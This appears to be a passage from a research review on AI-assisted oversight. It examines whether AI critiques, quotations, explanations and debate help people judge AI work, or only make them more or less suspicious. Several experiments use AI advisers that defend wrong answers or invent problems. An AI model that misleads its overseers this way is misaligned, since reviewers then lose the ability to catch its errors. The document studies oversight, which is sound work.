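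Some of the new criticisms may have been of sound summaries. Elsewhere in the study, people judged fewer than 70 per cent of the best models' summaries to be open to criticism. If the same was true here, where 78 of every 100 summaries were criticised, at least 8 of those 78 were sound. But the texts in this test were longer, so there was more for a summary to leave out, and the people who judged the other summaries may have missed flaws.

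### Summaries with a hidden flaw

Saunders and colleagues checked whether reviewers were accepting false critiques by looking at summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writers described the flaw, then judged whether reviewers had found it and whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid.

| Per 100 summaries with a hidden flaw | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
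|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the hidden flaw | 27 | 45 |
| Valid criticisms | 62 | 96 |
| Invalid criticisms (calculated) | 23 | 39 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Reviewers wrote more invalid criticisms with AI help, although the share of valid ones stayed nearly constant. This is because they wrote more criticisms in total, about 135 per 100 summaries instead of 85. About a third of the additional criticisms were invalid, compared with 27 per cent of those that reviewers wrote without help.

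The rise from 27 to 45 is still the study's best evidence that critiques improve discrimination, because a reviewer who only objected more often would seldom name the one flaw the writer had hidden. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. However, some of the gain may come from the AI rather than the reviewer, since a reviewer who copied a suggestion without checking it would also get credit if it named the flaw.

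Every summary in this check had a flaw, so reviewers could always make a valid criticism. Any criticism of a sound summary is invalid. If reviewers made invalid criticisms of sound summaries at the same average rate as in this check, and these were spread randomly across summaries, unaided reviewers would criticise about a fifth of sound summaries and aided reviewers about a third.

The data OpenAI released would allow a stricter test. For each question, a writer produced an honest summary and a misleading one, and reviewers rated both. If critiques improve discrimination, reviewers who see them should rate the misleading summary below the honest one more often than reviewers who don't. If critiques only make reviewers more suspicious, both ratings should fall and the order of the two summaries should stay much the same.

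### People working with CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested a stronger critic on code. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained mainly on programs with planted bugs. Paid programmers inserted a subtle bug into a program, then ranked several critiques of the program to teach the model which kind people preferred.

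The test used planted bugs and natural ones. The programmers who planted bugs checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for the AI. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had already marked down for a clear fault. They were less severe and easier for people to spot, as one would expect, since a person had already caught them.

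The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Those with AI help started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments but added their own less often. Other reviewers then compared the finished critiques without knowing who had written them.

People using CriticGPT covered the serious problems more completely than people working alone, but they also invented more problems, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. Reviewers who lowered their criterion for reporting a problem would also report more real problems and more false ones.

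The comparison with CriticGPT alone is better evidence of human judgment. The teams' critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, so people could tell at least some of its false comments from its true ones. Their edits did not make the critiques noticeably more useful overall. On natural bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques 60 per cent of the time and CriticGPT's 63 per cent of the time when each was compared with critiques by unaided people.

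The counts of invented problems also depend on the raters' judgment, and raters agreed less about whether a critique contained an invented problem than about whether it caught a known bug. They came from the same pool of people whose judgment CriticGPT was meant to improve, so they may have mistaken some plausible invented problems for real bugs.

### How the trade-off resembles an ROC curve

A long critique is more likely to mention a given bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust this balance. Their method generates 28 candidate critiques of each program and picks the one with the highest score:

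Score = predicted quality + length bonus × number of passages criticised

The predicted quality comes from a model trained on people's rankings. A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The researchers tried four settings, which averaged about two to five criticised passages. They then plotted the critiques' completeness against how well they avoided false and trivial complaints.

Varying the length bonus produces a curve that resembles an ROC curve, with the bonus acting as the criterion. People working with CriticGPT did better than any point on the curve for CriticGPT alone, an improvement that changing the length bonus could not provide.

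But an ROC curve requires some programs without bugs, and every program in this test had a known bug. The plot records false complaints about programs that a reviewer would be right to reject anyway. Its axes also show how often one critique beat another in a comparison, rather than hit and false-alarm rates.

McAleese and colleagues compare the trade-off to precision and recall. Precision is the share of a critic's claims that are true. Unlike d′, it depends on how many real problems the code contains, so the same critic will have lower precision on better code.

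Length is a further complication, because longer critiques can look less trustworthy even when each comment is just as reliable. If one comment in five is false regardless of a critique's length, 36 per cent of critiques with two comments will contain at least one false comment, as will 67 per cent of those with five.

The plot shows only one point for unaided people, so it can't show whether CriticGPT improved on what a less cautious person could do alone.

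### Answers that a reviewer had called flawless

CriticGPT also found fault with ChatGPT training answers, most of them not involving code, that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues showed these critiques to reviewers, who said in 24 per cent of cases that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who judged "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time.

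The 24 per cent applies only to answers that CriticGPT had criticised, whereas the 6 per cent applies to "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT was about five times as likely to criticise an answer that deserved a poor rating as one that did not, 24 per cent of the criticised answers would deserve a poor rating even if only 6 per cent of all the answers did. CriticGPT would then have been good at choosing which answers to recheck, but its written critiques might not have helped anyone see a flaw.

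The benefit also depends on how many answers CriticGPT criticised. If it criticised a quarter, reviewers would have downgraded 6 per cent of all answers, the same share as without critiques. If it criticised half, they would have downgraded 12 per cent. Reviewers may also have downgraded some answers by mistake because a false critique convinced them. A fair test would compare reviewers with and without critiques on the same criticised answers, and have experts judge which downgrades were right.

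Neither OpenAI study measured how often reviewers reject work known to be sound, so neither provides the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′. The omission is understandable, because it is easier to plant a bug than to prove that a program has none. Expert-checked sound solutions are also scarce, and Recchia and colleagues used theirs to test AI models, not people with AI help. Chen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on a set of items of which half were sound, and this design would also work with people.

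### Choosing between two answers

When a reviewer has to pick the better of two answers, the share of correct choices reflects discrimination alone, because any added suspicion applies to both answers. OpenAI ran this kind of test twice, and AI critiques made no clear difference to that share either time.

Saunders and colleagues tried a comparison task before asking reviewers to write criticisms. They treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as the right answer. Critiques written by people brought reviewers significantly closer to that judgment, but the gains from AI critiques were small and within the margin of error. The researchers abandoned the task because it needed far more data to show an effect.

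Their standard may have hidden some of the benefit. If a critique revealed a flaw that most of the five had missed, a reviewer who acted on it would have counted as wrong. McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem with programming-contest questions, where automated tests show which of two programs works. Reviewers saw an AI critique of each program and had 20 minutes to choose, without running the code. They did slightly better with the critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant.

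This was a hard test for the critic. The researchers generated many programs to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but used an early version of the critic to write only one critique of each program. They suspect this imbalance explains the result. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far better at code, but it does show that a critic can produce a lot of criticism without helping people decide which program is right.

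Reviewers also cannot raise their scores on multiple-choice questions by flagging more. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave exam questions to 32 graduates. On all five tests, the graduates were more accurate, by 2 to 8 percentage points, when they saw two answers and two critiques of those answers, all written by other people, than when they saw only the answers.

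AI critiques had less consistent effects. The table shows people's accuracy when they answered alone, when they saw two answers by an AI model, and when they also saw two critiques by the same model.

| Test and AI model | Alone | With AI answers | With AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 53% | 56% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 44% | 69% | 70% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 59% | 67% |
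| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 67% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding the critiques changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 points. If each percentage comes from 64 judgments, as the published figures suggest, the standard error of each change is about 9 points, so the critiques may have had no effect or a useful one. Wen and colleagues emphasise that people who judged the AI's output were usually more accurate than the AI. That supports human review but does not isolate the benefit of the critiques.

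### Code review that starts from an AI's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short Java and Python programs. The 12 programs contained 48 planted issues. About 70 per cent were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional bugs.

Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. They reviewed one alone, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written that review but told the developers that an AI had produced it. The study analysed 24 reviews under each condition.

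| | Working alone | Starting from ChatGPT's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues that developers added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
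| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

With ChatGPT's help, developers reported about four more issues per program but found no more of the planted ones. Planted issues therefore made up a smaller part of their reports, roughly 2 in 12 instead of 2 in 8. Two outside developers rated the issues' severity from 1 (need not delay approval) to 3 (must delay approval). Planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found alone 1.8, and other issues from ChatGPT 1.6. For example, ChatGPT suggested adding comments to code that was already clear but missed a bug that made a function convert numbers to base 8 instead of 16.

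Tufano and colleagues conclude that AI reviews help developers find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. This looks more like a greater readiness to comment than better discrimination. But a low-severity comment can still be correct, and the researchers did not independently check which comments were correct. Developers kept an average of 89 per cent of the issues ChatGPT raised, which shows only that they considered them valid.

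The study is also too small to rule out a real benefit. The estimated odds of finding a planted issue were nearly identical with and without ChatGPT's review, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about half to twice the odds without it. For a developer who finds 50 per cent of the planted issues alone, that interval corresponds to finding between 33 and 66 per cent with the AI's help. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the statistical model treats issues in the same review as independent.

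ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept those and searched the rest of the code as well as they did alone, they would have found about 71 per cent, assuming that ChatGPT's misses were unrelated to theirs. Tufano and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to bias, because developers concentrated on the lines that the AI had commented on. The shortfall may also have arisen because ChatGPT found easy issues that the developers would have found anyway.

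The line counts support the first explanation less strongly than they seem to. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with AI help as without it, but developers with AI help commented on more of the same lines as each other. This overlap would increase even if they searched just as carefully, because those who reviewed the same program started from the same list. Developers working alone found about half of the four issues in the complete review, so about 5.7 of their 7.7 issues were not on its list. Developers who started from the complete review added 5.6 issues, which suggests that they searched as hard as those working alone.

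Evidence from real projects makes it less likely that people and ChatGPT find the same issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human and ChatGPT comments on 179 proposed code changes. ChatGPT raised 10 per cent of the issues that the human reviewers had raised, and about 40 per cent of its additional issues were meaningful. But the overlap could be much greater in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, because they counted a short list of planted issues, while reviewers of a real change can comment on many things.

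If two reviewers of the same code both start from the same AI review, their comments will together cover less of the program than if they had started without it. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has inspected the code, as in the original procedure for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. They found no time savings from the AI review to offset this extra step, and developers were about equally confident in all three conditions.

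*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on code review agents, still cites this experiment as evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. Newer models may find many more of the serious issues, which the complete review was meant to simulate. Developers kept nearly everything in that review and so found nearly all the planted issues. But every item in it was true, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false one. Every program contained planted issues, so the experiment also can't show how often an AI review would lead developers to reject sound code.

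### Newer experiments that score people's decisions

Some recent experiments ask people for a decision instead of a list of faults, so wrongly rejecting sound work counts against them. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked people who spoke only one language whether they would share a machine translation, first without help and then with feedback on its quality. Explanations by a language model made their decisions significantly more accurate, but simply highlighting possible errors did not. (Feedback that let people compare the original with the translation worked better still.)

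This is some of the most favourable evidence that written criticism helps people who cannot judge the work themselves. Explanations may have been more useful than highlights because they can describe how an error changes the meaning. But accuracy could also have improved through a shift in criterion, since any warning would help people who had been too willing to share translations.

In a related experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and help from a GPT-4 model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. At the model's 75 per cent accuracy, a loss of 3 percentage points on its right answers would cancel a gain of 9 points on its wrong ones. Greater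 scepticism towards the model could produce this pattern without any improvement in discrimination.

*EduPanel* (2026) tests whether experts can spot bad AI feedback. Twelve experts scored teaching videos on ten dimensions, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had altered 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points, making 17 too harsh and 9 too generous, and compared these with 80 correct scores. Because the experts saw both good and bad feedback, researchers can calculate a d′ for how well they told the two apart.

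This d′ might overstate how well the experts check the AI's reasoning. An expert who has just given a video 4 points can tell that something is odd when the AI gives it 2, without reading the AI's reasons. Reviewers who see a critique before forming their own opinion can't make that comparison.

The same question applies to AI feedback on people's own work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI tool at Penda Health, a healthcare provider, that comments on clinicians' notes and treatment plans during real visits. In an evaluation of an early version, raters scored the AI's feedback from 1 to 5, with 1 for harmful advice such as a prompt to order unnecessary tests. The evaluation also kept the clinicians' notes from before and after the feedback. Penda found some improvements in care, and records like these can also show when the AI persuaded a clinician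 to change a correct decision.

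## Experiments that vary what the assistant shows

An AI assistant that checks a piece of work can show a reviewer the sources it found, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Researchers can show different parts of the same output to different reviewers to find out which parts help reviewers judge the work and which only persuade them.

### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

Jain and colleagues made this comparison at Google DeepMind, using sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. A specially trained model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

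They focused on 280 sentences for which this confidence was 62 per cent or lower, because people still did better than the model in that range. The model was right about only 60.5 per cent of these sentences. Online raters, in groups of about 72, judged sentences either without help or with one of nine forms of assistance.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
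|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |
| Two arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(One chart caption puts unaided accuracy at 69.3 per cent, but the appendix gives 67.3, which fits the split in the last two columns.)

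Only the quotations significantly raised raters' overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They improved accuracy where the AI was right without reducing it where the AI was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more where the AI was right, bringing accuracy to 84 per cent with a confidence score and 86 per cent without one. But they made raters significantly less accurate where the AI was wrong.

The evidence that quotations help is not quite conclusive. If none of the nine forms worked, the chance of at least one result this strong would be up to about one in five. The quotations were also not significantly better than the full output. In a follow-up, 264 people with quotations were right 75.1 per cent of the time, which agrees with the first result, but the follow-up had no unaided group for comparison and some participants had done the task before.

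### How much trust in a verdict is too much

The raters' losses where the AI was wrong count as over-reliance, but even raters who gave the AI's verdict exactly the weight it deserves would do worse on those items than they would alone. Suppose that the raters and the AI are each as accurate on true sentences as on false ones, and that their errors are independent. A rater who is right 67.3 per cent of the time alone and weighs the verdict ideally would be right 82 per cent of the time where the AI is right and 49 per cent where it is wrong. The overall figure would be 69 per cent, close to what the raters achieved with the full output.

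So these raters may not have trusted the verdict much more than they should have. A verdict that is right only 60.5 per cent of the time cannot help much. The quotations raised raters' accuracy to 73.3 per cent, which suggests that the quotations contained information the verdict lacked. The AI may have found the right source even when it drew the wrong conclusion.

Paying for accuracy did not change the pattern. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 per cent right. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from about 61 to 67 per cent on the sentences the AI got wrong (p = 0.049). Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate on those sentences than those without AI help.

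### What the accuracy figures leave open

The study does not show whether quotations improved discrimination (d′) or shifted the criterion (c), because neither the main results nor the appendices give separate figures for accurate and inaccurate sentences.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of the sentences were inaccurate, and that unaided raters flagged 70 per cent of the inaccurate ones and 33.4 per cent of the accurate ones. Two quite different changes in these rates would produce the same gain in accuracy.

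| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70.0% | 33.4% | 67.3% | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Quotations make raters slower to flag | 58.5% | 23.0% | 73.3% | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Quotations improve discrimination | 73.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% | 1.24 | 0 |

In the second row, raters catch fewer errors than before. The results could still show the AI helping raters where it is right and doing no harm where it is wrong. In the example, this would happen if 89 per cent of the sentences the AI judged correctly were accurate and 64 per cent of the sentences it misjudged were accurate.

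The scoring makes a shift of this kind plausible. Raters could call a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", and the researchers counted both answers as "inaccurate". A rater who couldn't find a source for a true sentence might well have chosen "unsupported", and a page of quotations would discourage that answer. Raters would discriminate better if the quotations supported the true sentences and not the false ones, but if any relevant-looking quotation was enough to reassure them, only their criterion would have moved. The researchers have the correct label and the verdict for every rating, so they could calculate the two rates without a new experiment.

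### Explanations that defend an answer

The worry that explanations persuade people regardless of their merit is older than current models. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested people with an AI about as accurate as they were on three datasets. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not make the person and AI together more accurate. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' written explanations with search results in an experiment with 80 online workers. The workers relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong.

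Two experiments from 2026 make this comparison again and report enough data to calculate d′ and c. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30 per cent of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation by a language model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the evidence documents, but only some saw an explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

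| Display | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons: full article | 74% | 9% | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Irons: three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| Irons: AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.83 | 1.15 |
| Warren: evidence only | 64% | 27% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Warren: evidence and explained verdict | 61% | 24% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Warren: evidence and explained uncertainty | 68% | 29% | 1.03 | 0.05 |

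In the first experiment, the explanations left people about as able to tell right from wrong answers, but far less willing to reject any. With explanations, people missed 59 per cent of the errors instead of 26 per cent. Overall accuracy fell only from 85.7 to 80.8 per cent (p = 0.08), because most of the answers were right and people shown explanations accepted nearly all of those. The d′ for this group is uncertain because they rejected so few right answers. It would be 2.09 if the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent and 1.64 if it were 3 per cent. The shift in criterion is much too large for rounding to explain.

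The instructions probably made the shift worse. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually prompted the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway, so participants mistook a defence of the answer for a check on it. An AI told to find fault has the opposite bias and would probably push reviewers towards flagging sound work.

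Warren and colleagues found no such effect. Their explanations also supported the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong, but participants could open the evidence with one click. Explanations made people read less. Without an explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent with one, but the judgments of those who saw explanations were no worse. However, the experiment used only eight claims, and choosing to "do more research" can mean doubt about the evidence as well as disagreement with the AI.

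Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both discrimination (d′) and criterion (c). They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. All but one group had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Three groups saw the AI's recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. These groups needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than the group without AI did, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower. A fourth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation, and its criterion did not differ significantly from that of the unaided group. Discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only 20 judgments per person the study could easily have missed a modest change.

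### Two AIs that argue against each other

If one-sided arguments mainly shift the reviewer's criterion, arguments for both answers might cancel out and let the reviewer judge by the facts. This is one attraction of debate, a method proposed in 2018 in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides.

The debate display tested by Jain and colleagues did not have this effect. Raters who saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" did not rely too much on either, but the arguments did not help them. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the display had twice as much text as the next longest, so many raters may have skipped the text.

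Exchanges with several turns have done better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with firm views on COVID-19 judged claims about it as true or false. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o, which the judges could question. After three rounds with a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Final verdicts correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after single advice. Calling more claims false across the board would not normally double that correlation, so debate seems to have helped people discriminate better than single advice did.

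The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers made it defend the wrong answer half the time. When it contradicted a judge's first verdict, the judge switched 75 per cent of the time if the adviser was right and 51 per cent if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.65 for telling good advice from bad. If judges reacted the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, they would be more accurate than after the debate. Debate is the better safeguard when the adviser may be trying to deceive, but it may be unnecessary when the adviser is reliable.

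*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed the flagging threshold by having people choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028), while single advice left it near 50.

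The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent may be only partly due to better discrimination. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, and accuracy before the debate was worse than guessing. A debate that only made every judge unsure enough to guess would have raised accuracy to about 50 per cent. The percentages imply 92 judges, so the final 57.6 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, and its lead over guessing could be due to chance.

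Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the drop was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

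### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach keeps the content of the advice and changes when people see it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by committing to an answer first. This reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, although people may just have followed less advice overall, whether good or bad. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most, and people tended to perform better with systems they liked and trusted less.

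Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about which psychiatric patients might become violent. The methods failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has worsened automation bias in some studies, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can hurt performance. Judging first also takes time, so a busy reviewer may give a careless first verdict.

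### What happens with practice

Help that is useful to beginners can make practised reviewers less accurate. Jain and colleagues ran a later wave of experiments with the same pool of raters, many of whom had done similar work by then. Unaided accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences rose from 67.3 to 74.1 per cent. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, reduced accuracy to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004).

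This time the raters seem to have trusted the AI too much. On the same assumptions as before, a rater who is right 74.1 per cent of the time should give a weak verdict less weight than a beginner would and still gain about one point from it, but these raters lost four points. Although they had become better judges, they did not use their own judgment enough when they saw an AI verdict.

The same change accounts for much of the study's best overall result. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and used the raters' majority vote elsewhere. This method was right on 89.3 per cent of all 1,918 sentences with unaided raters and 91.3 per cent with raters who saw quotations, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. But the unaided votes came from the first wave. With practised raters, the figures were 90.3 per cent without quotations and 90.5 per cent with them, so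 combining people and AI still beat the AI alone, but the quotations added only 0.2 percentage points.

It is not clear what the raters had learned. They may have become better at finding errors or stopped marking true sentences as "unsupported", or weaker raters may have left the pool. Benk and Miller could separate the first two possibilities in their word task. Between the practice round and the test, d′ rose in every group, most among people who explored evidence without a recommendation. The criterion changed in only two groups, both of which saw recommendations, and people in them became even more willing to say that a theme was present.

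Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. This does not quite follow, because experts and novices could have the same average criterion across all five groups and still react differently to a recommendation. The participants were also members of the public, not professionals.

Training can be designed to avoid making reviewers more inclined to flag. The course for analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* included real photographs with blur and compression faults, to teach them that an odd-looking detail does not prove an image is fake. Reviewers who work with AI critics could similarly practise on sound work paired with a plausible objection.

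### When the overseer is an AI

AI models now do much of this reviewing themselves, and what they are shown can shift their criterion too. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer accounts of the assistant's checking raised the false-alarm rate. The experiment covered five models, 19 tasks and 4,551 judgments. The accounts ranged from none at all to an eight-step report, which for wrong recommendations included a false claim that the assistant had verified the requirement the restaurant failed. The researchers also varied whether each customer review included the name of the restaurant it described.

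| Overseer | Sound work rejected, unlabelled reviews (no account → longest) | Sound work rejected, labelled reviews (no account → longest) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear change |

When the models rejected a wrong recommendation, they named the requirement it broke 98 per cent of the time, so their near-perfect hit rate did not come from rejecting recommendations indiscriminately. When the reviews were unlabelled, about 60 per cent of the false alarms included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that objection, but three of the models still rejected more sound recommendations as the account grew longer, often because no review positively confirmed some requirement. Qwen's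 confidence was also about the same when it wrongly rejected a restaurant (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so a manager could not use it to screen out false alarms.

People may well behave differently from the models. Chen and colleagues tested no people on these tasks, and their models read a short set of reviews that always contained the evidence against a wrong choice. A person with a long file may take a detailed account of checking as a reason to skip it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, reassuring text made people accept more.

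The effect also varies among models. Dong and colleagues measured when 44 open models decide to act and found that a model's size did not determine its criterion. Two versions of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, fell on opposite sides of neutral. The wording of the task also matters. In *Represented but misread* (2026), five of six models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, shifted their answers 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as a stated base rate justified, whereas people usually shift too little. An organisation that replaces a human reviewer with an AI one, or one model with another, should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again.

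### Making the evidence easy to check

With the displays that seem to help people discriminate, checking a claim is easier than working out the answer. Critiques depend on the same condition. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this condition held. This may be why search results alone helped Jain and colleagues' raters so little. Raters given only search results spent longer on each sentence than any other group, but still had to find the relevant passage themselves. Raters shown the selected quotations did not have to find the passage, but still drew their own conclusions.

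Evidence also has to be placed where the reviewer is looking. Warren and colleagues report that people in an earlier study clicked on at least one source link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. When Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the claim, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. The assistant should also label the quotation with what it refers to, since a missing label was enough to make AI overseers reject sound work and could easily confuse a person too.

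The three-paragraph excerpts that Irons and colleagues supplied worked well for checking simple facts, such as the location of a study. But people with excerpts rejected more answers that drew on several parts of an article than people with the full text did, perhaps because they could not find everything they needed. A critique that quotes one passage may similarly make a reviewer suspicious of a summary that the rest of the document supports, so the reviewer needs access to the whole document.

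Withholding the verdict can make reviewers less accurate overall when the AI is much better than they are. Jain and colleagues' raters gained about 15 points of accuracy from seeing the reasoning and verdicts where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. The AI judged 87.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences correctly. If the raters reacted the same way to all of them, the full output would raise their accuracy by about 11 points, compared with about 7 for the quotations alone. However, they would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes with the full output.

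## AI review in use for code and scientific papers

Records from working systems show what reviewers do with AI critiques under real deadlines, with flaws at their usual frequency. In experiments, researchers decide in advance how many items are flawed, and participants know that someone will check their answers. The records cover far more items than any experiment, but most log only what happened to each comment. They seldom show whether the comment was right, which flaws everyone missed, or what the reviewer would have decided without the comment.

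### AI reviews at a scientific conference

AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system wrote the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. It worked in stages, using a code interpreter to test the mathematics and a web search to find related work, then criticising and revising its own draft. The organisers labelled the reviews as AI-written. The AI gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers.

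Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors. But they rated AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points) and for making technical errors (by 0.22). Among committee members, 46.6 per cent agreed that the AI had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

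Only 13.8 per cent of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and the survey can't show whether those changes were improvements. Every paper got an AI review, so there is no comparison group. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to answer.

In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues ran the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one planted error. It found 64 per cent of the errors, compared with 43 per cent for the same kind of model given a single prompt. The test measured only hits, and running the system on the unaltered papers as well would show how often it makes the same complaints when they are false.

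### How often the criticisms are correct

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The scientists rated 86 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82 per cent of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, compared with 92 per cent for each paper's best human reviewer and 79 per cent for its weakest. The scientists chose the best and weakest reviewers themselves, partly based on these same criticisms, so a typical human reviewer probably falls in between, close to the AI models.

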